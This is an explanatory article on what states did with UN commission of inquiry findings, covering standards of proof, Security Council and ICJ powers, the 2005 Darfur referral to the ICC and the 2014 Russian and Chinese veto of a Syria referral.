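# What states did with UN commissions' findings: referrals, vetoes and the investigative mechanisms that followed

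## What a UN commission's finding is and who can act on it

A United Nations commission of inquiry is a temporary body of experts that investigates alleged grave violations of human rights or the laws of war, reports its findings, and recommends next steps. It is not a court and cannot give orders. Some commissions are called "fact-finding missions", but there is no practical difference. The UN has set up dozens of them since the early 1990s, including for Darfur, Syria, North Korea and Myanmar.

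States have responded to the findings in very different ways. In 2005 the Security Council referred the situation in Darfur to the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to do the same for Syria. The General Assembly and the Human Rights Council later set up standing bodies to collect evidence on Syria and Myanmar for future trials, and in November 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, held Myanmar responsible for genocide. Proposals to halt the training of advanced AI models after an expert finding depend on the same link between a finding and a binding order.

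### What a commission produces

The main guide to UN commissions is *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), a handbook by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), which had by then supported or fielded close to 50 commissions and missions. The Security Council, the General Assembly, the Human Rights Council, the UN Secretary-General and the High Commissioner for Human Rights can each create a commission or mission. Whoever creates one also writes its mandate, which may cover a whole country (Syria), a region (Darfur) or the events around a single protest march (Côte d'Ivoire in 2004).

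A commission produces a report, normally public, on whether the events took place, which legal rules they broke, whether they amount to international crimes, who was responsible, and what would stop or remedy them. OHCHR advises investigators to look for two further independent sources for each piece of information, though one may be enough. An investigator who sees scars that fit an account of torture already has some corroboration. Governments under investigation often refuse entry, but commissions have still reached conclusions by interviewing people in neighbouring countries and relying on satellite images, video and official statements.

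A commission's report binds nobody because no state has given a commission the power to decide anything. Its members cannot compel a witness to appear, order an arrest or make a government open a prison. When the Human Rights Council set up the North Korea commission in 2013, it could only "urge" the government to allow unrestricted access. The same limit applies when the Security Council asks for the inquiry, as it did for Darfur in 2004. The Security Council can bind states, but the experts' findings acquire legal force only if it votes again.

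Confidentiality also limits what a commission can pass on. A witness may let investigators use her account in the report but refuse to let them share it with anyone else, including the ICC. OHCHR's rule is that they then do not share it. A prosecutor who reads a damning paragraph may therefore have to find the witness again and start over.

### The levels of proof

If soldiers have killed two hundred people in a village and investigators suspect a colonel of ordering the killings, how much evidence they need depends on who is deciding and for what purpose.

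Most commissions work with "reasonable grounds to believe" or the similar "reasonable suspicion". The North Korea commission took the phrase to mean a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that something happened. Suppose forty survivors, interviewed separately in a refugee camp, give matching accounts, satellite images show the village burnt on the day they name, and several survivors describe the badge of the colonel's brigade. A commission could then report that the massacre happened and that the brigade carried it out. It would probably be more guarded about the colonel himself. When the Darfur commission identified perpetrators, it claimed only that reliable material tended to show that a person "may reasonably be suspected" of involvement. A few commissions have used a stricter test, such as the 2011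 Libya commission, which applied the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

Under Article 58 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, judges issue an arrest warrant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction and if arrest appears necessary (International Criminal Court, 2021). "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also the commission's wording, but the judges apply it to one man. Burnt houses and forty matching accounts show what the brigade did, but not the colonel's part in it. The prosecutor has to connect him to the killings, for example through a radio operator who heard him give the order, because Article 25 makes a person who orders a crime liable for it if the crime then occurs. The prosecutor also has to fit the killings into a legal category. Murder is a crime against humanity only as part of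 a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, carried out under a state's or an organisation's policy, and the colonel must have known of that attack. To show that there was such an attack, the prosecutor needs evidence from other villages, even though it adds nothing to the proof that this massacre took place.

Once the colonel is in custody, the judges hold a hearing to confirm the charges, and the test under Article 61 rises to "substantial grounds to believe". The statute does not define how much higher this is than "reasonable", but the colonel now has lawyers, who receive the charges and supporting evidence before the hearing and can challenge both. They might argue that the radio operator bore a grudge, or that another officer had command that week. The prosecutor can still rely on documents and summaries instead of live witnesses, but needs evidence that withstands these challenges,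 such as a duty log showing that the colonel was in command on the day. The judges can send some charges to trial and decline others, or adjourn and ask the prosecutor to consider finding more evidence.

To convict, the trial judges must be convinced of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the prosecutor bears the burden of proof throughout (Article 66). At trial, the defence can question the radio operator. The prosecution must rule out every other reasonable account, including that a deputy gave the order or that the soldiers acted without one. A commission does not set out to prove guilt, so many findings that are sound by its standard would fail at trial.

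A genocide case before the ICJ is separate from a criminal prosecution. The defendant is a state, and the judges do not decide whether any individual is guilty or send anyone to prison. The state that brings the case must prove genocide by evidence that is "fully conclusive", and the judges must be "fully convinced". Adnan's *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* traces the "fully conclusive" standard to the court's judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia. At the January 2026 hearings in The Gambia's case against Myanmar, the parties disputed whether the ICJ's standard equals proof beyond reasonable doubt. Counsel for The Gambia said the ICJ had never adopted the criminal standard and should not import it, while Myanmar's counsel argued that the two standards were comparable.

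In practice, the difficulty is mostly in proving intent. Killing two hundred villagers, whoever ordered it, is genocide only if the perpetrators meant to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Governments seldom write this intent down, so judges usually have to infer it from a pattern of conduct, and it must be the only inference they could reasonably draw. Evidence from one village is far too little for that. The applicant state would need to show, for example, that soldiers attacked one group's villages across a region and left its neighbours' houses standing, that they targeted children, and that the army's leaders had spoken of the group in ways consistent with an intent to destroy it. Klamberg (2026) points out in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that the intent to destroy need not be the only intent. An army can want to defeat an insurgency and to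 destroy a people at the same time.

The International Court of Justice still required both conclusive evidence and a single reasonable inference when it ruled against Myanmar, according to the law firm Akin's note *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). A commission's report can still be used as evidence in such a case. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges assessed the weight of the UN fact-finding mission's reports alongside witness testimony and other material. Adnan had argued before the judgment that the court should not reject a mission's work for using a lower standard, since the court applies its own. That seems right, and it also means a commission's conclusion can never settle the matter for the court.

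### Who can act on a report

The Security Council has the strongest powers. Under Chapter VII of the Charter of the United Nations, it can determine that a situation threatens the peace, and then impose measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations, or authorise military action. All UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions (Article 25). Under Article 27, a decision that is not procedural needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members and no vote against from the five permanent members, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the Council's practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto. Any seven members can also block a resolution by withholding their votes. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement, mainly under Chapter VI, so a permanent member can veto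 Chapter VII measures against itself or an ally.

Under Chapter VII, the Council can refer a situation to the ICC, as it first did for Darfur. The court can also obtain jurisdiction without the Council if a member state refers a situation, or if the prosecutor opens an investigation on his or her own initiative after judges agree that there is a reasonable basis for it (Articles 13 to 15 of the Rome Statute). When deciding whether to ask the judges for permission, the prosecutor may use information from UN organs, and a commission's report is an obvious source.

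For the crimes at issue in these inquiries, both of those routes require that the crime took place on a member state's territory or that the accused is a member's national, unless a non-member accepts the court's jurisdiction by declaration (Article 12). If the colonel's country never joined and he killed compatriots at home, the court has jurisdiction over him only if the Council refers the situation or his government consents. The ICC must also leave a case alone where a state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. The Council can suspend an investigation or prosecution for twelve months at a time under Article 16, but any one permanent member can keep the case going by vetoing the suspension.

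In the General Assembly every UN member has one vote and nobody has a veto. Decisions on important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, need a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. But the Assembly can do little to states beyond making recommendations. If a question of peace and security calls for action, Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer it to the Security Council. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a situation while the Council is exercising its functions there, unless the Council asks it to. The Assembly has more control over the UN itself. It can create subsidiary bodies (Article 22) and approve the budget that pays for them, and these powers allowed it to set up an evidence-gathering body for Syria without the Council.

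The Human Rights Council has 47 member states, elected by the General Assembly. It decides by simple majority, and no member has a veto. It created most of the recent commissions, receives their reports, and can extend their mandates or set up a successor body. It can condemn a government but cannot impose sanctions or send a case to the ICC.

A single state can bring a case to the ICJ if a treaty gives that court jurisdiction over both sides. The Gambia did this against Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, and no UN body had to vote on it. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) describes the case as the first under that treaty from a country with no direct connection to the alleged crimes. But a case under the Genocide Convention has to concern duties under that treaty, so a commission's finding of crimes against humanity is not by itself enough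 to bring a claim.

Many states let their national courts try certain grave crimes that foreigners committed against other foreigners abroad, a power called universal jurisdiction. Prosecutors in these states can use a commission's report as a lead without waiting for the UN. A conviction binds the defendant like any other criminal judgment, but the suspect usually has to enter the country first, for instance to apply for asylum.

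### Preserving evidence, punishing people, stopping a state

These results come from different institutions, and one can arrive without the others, though people often call them all "accountability". Suppose investigators obtain a recording of the colonel's order. An investigative mechanism, such as the one for Syria, can authenticate it, store it and organise it with other evidence into a case file for a prosecutor. The Assembly for Peace Handbook's *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2024) records that the UN Secretary-General called this work "quasi-prosecutorial" because it goes beyond a commission's mandate. The work does not include bringing charges. The recording may lead to a conviction in fifteen years' time, but until then it does not protect the next village on the brigade's route.

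Punishing a colonel does not change his government's policy. An arrest warrant can have some preventive effect, since Article 58 allows the ICC to issue one to keep a suspect from continuing the crime. But the ICC depends on states to make the arrest, and another officer can take over the colonel's brigade.

Stopping the campaign itself requires an order to the state, and of the institutions described here, only the Security Council and the ICJ can issue one that is binding under international law. The ICJ can do so in its final judgment or, while a case is pending, through interim orders called provisional measures. In its 2026 judgment, the court ordered Myanmar to end its continuing breaches of the Genocide Convention. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) explained that the ruling established the state's responsibility but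 left open the criminal guilt of individual commanders. The court cannot enforce its orders itself. If a state disobeys a judgment, Article 94 of the Charter allows the other side to turn to the Security Council, where enforcement measures again need nine votes and no veto.

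## Darfur, 2005: a commission's findings lead to a referral

On 31 March 2005 the Security Council referred the situation in Darfur, a region of western Sudan, to the ICC, 65 days after a commission of inquiry had recommended it. This was the Council's first referral to the court. Rebels in Darfur had risen in 2003 against the Arab-dominated government in Khartoum, which fought them with its own forces and with the Janjaweed, Arab militias who attacked villages on horses and camels.

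### What the commission found

The Council itself had requested a commission in September 2004 to investigate the reported violations, determine whether genocide had occurred, and identify the perpetrators so that they could be held accountable. Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed five members and gave them three months. Their chairman was Antonio Cassese, an Italian law professor and the first president of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The commission had money for only 13 investigators, forensic experts and other specialists, but the Sudanese government let its members in and they visited all three Darfur states.

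The commission delivered its findings on 25 January 2005 in the United Nations' *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur to the Secretary-General* (2005). It held the government and the Janjaweed responsible for killings, torture, rape, pillage and the destruction of villages throughout Darfur, on a scale that might amount to crimes against humanity. About 1.65 million people had fled their homes within Darfur, and more than 200,000 had crossed into Chad. Sudanese officials said their forces had been fighting an insurgency. The commission thought it likely that rebels had been present in very few of the attacked villages, and judged the attacks disproportionate even where rebels were present. It also found credible evidence that rebels had murdered civilians and looted, though without a systematic pattern.

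The commission concluded that the government "has not pursued a policy of genocide", because it did not find that the central government intended to destroy a protected group. It had no doubt about the killings and the destruction of crops and homes. It found it harder to decide whether the victims formed a protected group, since the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa shared a religion and a language with their attackers and had often intermarried with them. It accepted that they did because the two sides had come to see each other as "African" and "Arab".

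The commission's main example was an attack in January 2004 on Wadi Saleh, a cluster of 25 villages with about 11,000 Fur inhabitants. The attackers gathered those who had not escaped and executed 15 people from a written list and seven local leaders. They then executed 205 young men whom they called rebels, but left about 800 people alive. The commission inferred that the attackers wanted to kill suspected rebels and empty the villages. It also noted that attackers had spared some villages where Arabs and Africans lived together, and that the government generally let aid organisations feed and treat people in the camps.

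This reasoning is open to challenge, because sparing some of a group does not rule out an intent to destroy part of it. The Yugoslavia tribunal had already found genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed the men and boys and drove out the women and children. The commission had a partial answer, since the attackers at Wadi Saleh also spared many of the young men. It left open whether individual officials had acted with genocidal intent, which it said only a court could decide, and added that crimes against humanity might be just as grave.

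The commission also listed 51 suspects: 10 senior officials of the central government, 17 local officials, 14 Janjaweed, 7 rebels and 3 officers of a foreign army. It kept the names secret to protect witnesses and because the suspects had not had a chance to defend themselves. It required less evidence to name a suspect than a judge at the Yugoslavia tribunal needed to order a suspect's provisional detention. The commission gave Annan the names in a sealed file and asked him to pass it to the ICC prosecutor. It gave a second sealed file, containing the evidence, to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also to be passed to the prosecutor. This second file had careful accounts of interviews but no signed witness statements, so a prosecutor would still have to build the cases.

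The commission strongly recommended a referral to the ICC. It considered Sudan's courts unable and unwilling to try the suspects. Sudan had signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but had not ratified it, so the ICC needed either a referral or Sudan's consent. The commission argued that the ICC already existed and could start at once, while a new international tribunal would be slow and expensive. It also argued that a mixed court of Sudanese and foreign judges would require an agreement with the government whose members were under suspicion.

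### How the resolution avoided a veto

France initiated the referral. Resolution 1593 passed by 11 votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, China and the United States abstaining. The speeches in the United Nations' *Security Council Refers Situation in Darfur, Sudan, to Prosecutor* (2005) explain most of the positions.

The American representative, Anne Patterson, said that her government would have preferred a hybrid tribunal in Africa and objected in principle to the ICC trying nationals of states that had never joined, including Americans. She said the United States did not oppose the resolution because states needed to act together against impunity in Sudan and because the text protected US nationals from investigation or prosecution. A veto would also have been awkward for the United States because Secretary of State Colin Powell had called the killings in Darfur genocide in September 2004.

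China's representative, Wang Guangya, agreed that the perpetrators should face justice but wanted Sudanese courts to try them. He opposed a referral without Sudan's consent and warned against endangering the peace process between the north and south of the country. These objections explain why China did not vote in favour, but Wang did not say why it had not vetoed the referral. Part of the reason was probably that China would have had to block it alone, since Russia had voted in favour and the United States had abstained.

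Washington obtained two main concessions. One, in paragraph 6, gives states outside the ICC the sole right to try personnel they contribute to operations in Sudan authorised by the Council or the African Union, for acts connected with those operations, unless they waive that right. The exemption does not extend to all foreigners, and would not obviously cover the three foreign officers on the commission's list, who had fought in a personal capacity. Brazil supported a referral but abstained because of the exemption. The Philippine representative called the ICC "a fatality in the resolution".

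Paragraph 7 kept the UN from paying for any of the investigations or trials. The Rome Statute allows for UN money in such cases, subject to the General Assembly's approval, and the commission had expected that the UN might bear some of the cost. The Council left the entire cost to the ICC's member states and voluntary donors. Patterson warned that the United States might withhold funding if anyone tried to reverse this. Both concessions reappeared in the 2014 draft resolution on Syria.

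A weakness in paragraph 2 of the resolution did more damage later. The Council obliged Sudan and the other parties to the conflict to cooperate fully with the court, but only urged other states to do so. Non-members of the ICC other than Sudan therefore had no duty to cooperate, while members were already bound by the Rome Statute. The resolution also set no penalty for refusing and no procedure for handling refusals. The Council did not take up the commission's other main proposal, a body to compensate the victims.

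France, Denmark and Russia all cited the commission's report when the Security Council voted on the referral, and the Philippine representative said that a failure to act two months after receiving it would have made the Council irrelevant. The commission had also given the Council a specific proposal, with reasons for rejecting the alternatives. But its findings did not change the American objection to the court, which the sponsors had to address in the text of the resolution. The Security Council can also refer a situation without a commission's findings. It referred Libya to the ICC on 26 February 2011, one day after the Human Rights Council decided to set up a commission there and months before that commission reported.

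### Warrants, and one conviction

The ICC's prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, decided to open an investigation on 1 June 2005, according to the ICC's *The Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reports* (2005). In 2007 the judges issued warrants for Ahmed Haroun, a senior security official, and Ali Kushayb, a Janjaweed leader. Warrants for President Omar al-Bashir followed in 2009 and 2010, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026).

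The 2009 warrant for al-Bashir covered war crimes and crimes against humanity but left out genocide. The judges had reasoned, much like the commission, that genocidal intent was not the only conclusion the evidence allowed. The appeals judges ruled that requiring it to be the only conclusion was too strict for an arrest warrant, and the 2010 warrant added genocide. Al-Bashir has never stood trial on these charges, so no court has decided whether he is guilty of genocide.

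Al-Bashir stayed in office for another nine years and continued to travel. South Africa in 2015 and Jordan in 2017 let him enter and leave, although both were ICC members with a duty to arrest him. Non-members such as China, which he visited in 2011, had no such duty. ICC judges reported several states to the Security Council for failing to arrest him, but the Council took no measures against any of them. In 2017 the judges found that South Africa had broken its obligations but decided not to report it, partly because the earlier reports had achieved nothing. China, which had disliked the referral from the start, could have vetoed any penalty.

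The Sudanese army removed al-Bashir in April 2019 after months of protests and imprisoned him, but declined to hand him over to the ICC. It also imprisoned Haroun and declined to hand him over, and he left prison after it was attacked during the current war. Abdalla and Magdy (2026), in *Sudan’s Military Again Detains International Criminal Court Fugitive Haroun, Lawyers Say*, report that the military authorities detained him again on 8 November 2026. His lawyers linked the arrest to remarks he had made on a podcast about his party and the army, which are unrelated to the ICC warrant. More than a dozen organisations and public figures have since called for his transfer, and allAfrica's *Soudan* (2026) describes a letter to the Security Council and other bodies that invokes resolution 1593, in which the Council ordered Sudan to cooperate with the court in 2005.

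Kushayb, the exception, surrendered in the Central African Republic in June 2020, so his case did not depend on Khartoum handing him over. The prosecution charged him with 31 counts over attacks in West Darfur in 2003 and 2004, and 74 witnesses testified, according to the American Society of International Law. On 6 October 2025 the judges convicted him on 27 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity. On 9 December they sentenced him to 20 years and deducted the time since 9 June 2020 (ICC, *Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman (‘Ali Kushayb’) Sentenced to 20 Years of Imprisonment*, 2025), so his term ends by June 2040.

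The Council referred Darfur to the ICC just over two months after the commission's report. The first conviction from that referral, Kushayb's, came 20 years and six months later. Much of that delay came from the lack of arrests, as the court had Kushayb in custody for only a little over five of those years.

### Did the referral deter anyone?

Some states that voted for the referral expected it to prevent crimes as well as punish them. The French representative told the Council that the referral would prevent the violations from continuing, and the British representative hoped it would be "a salutary warning" to others who might be tempted. The commission had predicted that prosecutions would help restore peace.

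In April 2023 war broke out between the Sudanese army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed. Massacres in El Geneina, in West Darfur, killed thousands of civilians that year. In October 2025 the RSF captured El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, after an 18-month siege. Eyewitnesses said fighters killed people who were fleeing and went door to door to kill others, according to allAfrica's *Sudan*. UN experts found that the attack bore "hallmarks of genocide", Abdalla and Magdy report. The worst of the killing came in late October, about three weeks after the ICC convicted Kushayb of crimes in Darfur.

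RSF commanders could still face the court, because Resolution 1593 covers Darfur from 1 July 2002 and has no end date. In July 2023 the prosecutor announced an investigation into the new fighting. The United Nations' *Rapid Support Forces Abuses Repeated "Town after Town" in Darfur* reports that Deputy Prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan told the Council in January 2026 that the crimes of El Geneina were recurring in El Fasher and would continue until the war and the sense of impunity behind it ended.

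The French prediction was therefore wrong. The referral may still have restrained some commanders at some point over twenty years, but this is hard to test because nobody can observe Darfur without it. Defenders can also argue that a threat of prosecution only works if people believe it. When the new war began, the ICC had not convicted anyone for crimes in Darfur, and Sudan had held al-Bashir for four years without surrendering him, so an RSF commander had little reason to expect a trial in The Hague. This is a fair defence of prosecution as a deterrent but a weak defence of referrals, because the Council that made this referral did nothing to make the threat credible.

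The court's work in 2026 has depended on who controls which territory. Khan's office concluded in January that the RSF had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity in El Fasher, and it appeared to be preparing applications for arrest warrants. It was also documenting reports of crimes by the army. By July its investigators had interviewed key witnesses and were using their evidence to link the crimes to senior perpetrators, according to allAfrica. The government had helped a team work in Port Sudan and answered most of the office's requests, while the RSF had not responded at all. Khan asked for international action to prevent similar atrocities in another city, El Obeid. Her office said in October that the El Fasher investigation was still under way, allAfrica reported.

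The government cooperates selectively with the ICC, supporting prosecutions of its present enemy but not handing over its former leaders. allAfrica's *Sudan Urges UN Security Council to Expedite ICC Action On Darfur Crimes* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government urged the Council to speed up the court's work and help bring about arrest warrants, arguing that delay encourages impunity. At the same briefing, Khan was still asking the government to surrender the three remaining fugitives.

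### What the referral made possible

Deterrence is only part of the case for the referral. Human Rights Watch pointed out at the time that the court had no other route to jurisdiction. Without the vote, the ICC could not have issued a warrant for al-Bashir or tried Kushayb. Kushayb's conviction was the first to result from a Council referral, and the court's first for persecution on grounds of gender. Human Rights Watch's *ICC’s Work Vital for Justice in Darfur* (2026) calls it the first opportunity for victims in Darfur to see a measure of justice at the court.

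Russia voted for the referral in 2005, but in January 2026 its delegate ridiculed the idea that one judgment in twenty years was a great victory and called the deputy prosecutor's briefing a waste of the Council's time. The delegate's count is accurate, but Russia and every other Council member could have pressed for penalties when states let al-Bashir travel.

The United States has gone further, imposing sanctions on Khan in 2025 and then denying her a visa, so she had to brief the Council by video link. In July 2026, in the week of her next briefing, Secretary of State Marco Rubio launched a campaign to "dismantle" the court, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

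These changes make the open-ended wording of the 2005 referral more valuable. It let the prosecutor investigate El Geneina and El Fasher without a new referral, which the Council seems unlikely to approve today.

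## Syria, 2014: Russia and China veto a referral

France asked the Security Council to refer Syria to the ICC, in a draft resolution that reused much of the wording of the 2005 Darfur referral. Russia and China vetoed it on 22 May 2014, the first time a permanent member had vetoed an ICC referral. The war had grown out of protests in March 2011 against the government of President Bashar al-Assad, and it had killed more than 160,000 people by the day of the vote.

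### What the commission asked for

The Human Rights Council created a commission of inquiry on Syria in August 2011, with the Brazilian human rights expert Paulo Sérgio Pinheiro as its chairman. The Syrian government refused to let the investigators in, but by January 2014 they had carried out 2,648 interviews and analysed photographs, videos, satellite images and medical records.

In the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international commission of inquiry* (2014), the commission applied its usual standard of reasonable grounds to believe and concluded that government forces and allied militias were committing murder, torture, rape and enforced disappearance as crimes against humanity. They had dropped barrel bombs on whole districts of Aleppo and were starving besieged towns into surrender. More than 250,000 people were living under siege. Armed opposition groups had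 committed war crimes, including murder, torture and hostage-taking, and their systematic torture of detained civilians in Raqqa amounted to a crime against humanity. The commission also found that the nerve agent sarin had been used several times, but it did not have enough evidence to say who used it.

The Syria commission asked the Security Council to refer the situation "to justice, possibly to the International Criminal Court". Syria had signed the Rome Statute but not ratified it, so the ICC needed a referral unless Assad's government consented. The request was vaguer than the Darfur commission's, which had compared the ICC with the alternatives and rejected them, although the Syria commission had already concluded in February 2013 that the ICC was the right venue. The request also had a weaker claim on the Security Council's attention, because the Security Council had asked for the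 Darfur inquiry itself, whereas the Syria commission had to ask the Human Rights Council to send its report on to New York. But the Syria commission's tone was sharper, and it blamed the five permanent members' inaction for giving armed groups and their backers room to multiply.

### How the draft came to a vote

Switzerland and 57 other states had asked the Council for a referral in January 2013. Nobody put one to a vote for more than a year, partly because diplomats expected Russia to reject it and partly because some feared Assad would never leave office if he faced an arrest warrant.

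Both reasons weakened in early 2014. Talks in Geneva between the government and the opposition collapsed in February, and the mediator, Lakhdar Brahimi, resigned on 13 May. On 15 April France showed Council members photographs from a Syrian military police photographer code-named Caesar, who had left the country with some 55,000 images, many showing starved and tortured bodies. Security Council Report's *Syria* (2014), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council, suggests that this meeting helped win over Chad, Nigeria and Rwanda.

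France negotiated the text with the United States for four weeks before sending it to the other permanent members on 7 May and to the whole Council on 12 May. The Council met only once to negotiate it, on 14 May, and by then France's agreement with the United States left little room for changes.

### The draft, clause by clause

The draft covered crimes by all the Syrian sides in the conflict since March 2011, namely the Syrian authorities, pro-government militias and non-state armed groups. It did not blame any side more than the others. The commission had not found the sides equally responsible, and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Navi Pillay, had told the Council in April that the government's crimes far outweighed the opposition's. France apparently chose neutral wording to make the text easier for Russia to accept.

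The draft referred only one particular conflict, between three named kinds of party, which also addressed an American worry about Israel. Israel has occupied most of Syria's Golan Heights since 1967. It is not a member of the ICC, but a referral of everything that happened on Syrian territory could in theory have given the court jurisdiction over Israeli conduct there. Security Council Report found that the other Council members accepted the wording and that none of them wanted to use Syria to bring Israel before the court. Syria's ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, objected that the draft shielded "Israeli war criminals".

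Paragraph 7 of the draft resolution would have exempted nationals of states outside the ICC, other than Syria, from the court's jurisdiction if they took part in operations that the Council had established or authorised. The United States had won similar exemptions in the Darfur and Libya referrals. France, Britain and the United States discussed dropping the condition about Council authorisation, which would have exempted many more people, but could not agree to do so.

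The United States started bombing Islamic State in Syria in September 2014, and Russia started its own air campaign a year later. The Council authorised neither, so paragraph 7 would not have exempted the crews. The referral may not have covered them anyway, since it named only the Syrian authorities, militias and armed groups.

Paragraph 8 left the costs to the ICC's member states and voluntary donors, as in 2005. Argentina's ambassador, María Cristina Perceval, argued that the Council had no right to decide this because the Charter gives the General Assembly control of the UN budget. She also thought paragraph 7 would have had no legal effect, since the Council cannot amend the Rome Statute and the court decides its own jurisdiction. Argentina voted for the draft but declined to sponsor it. Chad, which also voted in favour, said that victims would find such exemptions hard to accept. The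 sponsors kept both clauses because the United States could not have supported the draft without them.

The cooperation clause had the same weakness as the one on Darfur. It bound Syria and the armed groups but, as Human Rights Watch (2014) pointed out, did not oblige other states outside the ICC to cooperate. An earlier draft, written with the Council's failure to act when states let al-Bashir travel in mind, committed the Council to follow up on cooperation, arrests and the transfer of suspects to The Hague. A late amendment replaced this with a general promise of "effective follow-up", possibly because the sponsors wanted the votes of Chad and Nigeria, which had both received al-Bashir as a visitor. The draft kept one practical improvement, a requirement that Syria respect the immunity of ICC staff. Libyan captors had held four ICC staff members for nearly a month in 2012.

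### The vote

Thirteen members voted for the draft, Russia and China voted against, and nobody abstained. The official record, the UN Security Council's *7180th meeting* (2014), lists 65 sponsoring states by name, and the British, Australian and Lithuanian ambassadors cited the same number. Besheer's *Russia, China Veto UN Resolution Referring Alleged Syria Abuses to ICC* (2014) also gives 65, but The Moscow Times' *Russia, China Veto UN Bid to Refer Syria to International Court* (2014) gives 62. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, spoke of 64 because she was counting the states that had joined the United States.

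### The reasons for the vetoes, and how they have held up

Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the draft was an attempt to use the ICC to prepare for outside military intervention. He reminded the Council that France's foreign minister had recently criticised Washington for not bombing Syria the previous autumn. The French ambassador, Gérard Araud, called the idea absurd and declined to argue about it. He could have answered that a referral does not authorise force, which requires a separate Council decision that Russia could also have vetoed.

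Churkin's suspicion had a basis in Libya, which the Council referred to the ICC in February 2011, three weeks before it authorised military action there. But vetoing the referral of Syria did not keep foreign air forces, including Russia's, out of the country. Besides the campaign against Islamic State, the United States struck Syrian government targets in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France.

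Russia and China argued that a referral would damage the search for peace. Churkin wanted the Council to use the pause after Brahimi's resignation to look for a way forward, including through local truces. He said the 2012 Geneva communiqué, an agreed outline for a political transition, already dealt with accountability and left it mainly to Syrians. China's representative, Wang Min, called for a ceasefire and a third round of talks. Before the vote, Araud had said that there was no peace process left to damage, citing Brahimi's statement to the Council that negotiations had no prospects. Brahimi had also told members that the government was refusing to discuss a transition.

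Araud was right about the situation in May 2014. It is harder to say whether a referral would have hurt the later talks, which resumed in 2016 and continued on and off for years. A warrant might have made Assad even less willing to step down, and al-Bashir's long stay in office after his own warrants gives some support to that view. But Assad never agreed to leave. He fled to Russia in December 2024 as rebels advanced on Damascus. The Council had given up a referral for the sake of a negotiated settlement, but by then no settlement had been reached and Syria had still not been referred.

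Wang also said that any use of the ICC had to respect a state's judicial sovereignty and the principle of complementarity, under which the court acts only if national courts do not. Ja'afari claimed that a Syrian committee and the country's judges had investigated 30,000 cases. Australia's ambassador had already told the Council that the Syrian authorities were among the perpetrators. Complementarity would still have applied after a referral, so genuine Syrian trials would have taken priority over the ICC.

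China's principle does not explain its vote either. China had the same reservations about referrals in 2005, when it abstained on Darfur, and in 2011, when it voted to refer Libya. In 2014, however, Russia also voted against the referral. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), China has cast 15 vetoes since 2007, all together with Russia, and it often abstains when Russia vetoes alone. If Russia had abstained on Syria, China probably would have too.

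Churkin's most substantial argument concerned Libya. He said the referral had added fuel to the conflict there and that the ICC had avoided the question of civilians killed by NATO bombs. The court had achieved little. It had issued three warrants in 2011, but rebels had killed one suspect, Muammar Gaddafi, and Libyans were holding the other two. The court had charged nobody over the bombing. Araud replied that crimes in Tripoli or Baghdad did not excuse those in Damascus, which was correct but did not address whether a referral would do any good.

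Churkin offered no evidence that the warrants had prolonged the fighting in Libya, and their effect is hard to separate from that of seven months of air strikes. Russia had also voted for the Libya referral, including its exemption for personnel from states that had not joined the court, such as the United States. If the problem was that the court lacked support, the Council could have promised more, as the deleted follow-up clause would have done.

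Churkin also accused the sponsors of double standards. He said the United States recommended the ICC to others but would not join it, and that Britain showed no enthusiasm for having the court examine its soldiers' conduct in Iraq. The charge against Washington was fair, as Argentina's and Chad's complaints about the exemption show, but neither charge is a reason to leave crimes in Syria untried. The ICC's prosecutor had reopened a preliminary examination of British conduct in Iraq nine days before the vote, and closed it in 2020 without a full investigation.

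He also dismissed the Caesar photographs as unconfirmed material from unverifiable sources. Araud said that experts from several countries had examined them and found that nobody could have altered them. In any case, the prosecutor would have had to resolve such doubts by testing the photographs before using them.

### A vote that everyone expected to fail

Churkin asked why France had put the draft to a vote "fully aware in advance of the fate it would meet". He thought the vote needlessly damaged the unity among the permanent members that had recently produced resolutions on Syria's chemical weapons and on humanitarian aid. Wang complained that the sponsors had forced a vote when they should have kept consulting. The sponsors did not deny that they had expected to lose, and Lithuania's ambassador said that everyone had known the outcome in advance.

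Power gave the fullest defence of seeking a referral. She admitted that governments had held back for years because they feared a veto, and said that Syria's victims deserved to have each Council member "counted and held to account". She told the Council about Qusai Zakarya, a survivor of the August 2013 chemical attack who was in the chamber, as an example of a witness the ICC would not hear. Araud said that silence about such crimes would be complicity.

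The warning about unity turned out to be exaggerated. In July 2014, less than two months later, the Council unanimously authorised the UN to deliver aid across Syria's borders without the government's consent, and in December 2015 it unanimously agreed on a plan for peace talks. The vetoes also showed that the route to the ICC through the Council was closed. States that wanted prosecutions began to look for another route, which they found in the General Assembly in December 2016.

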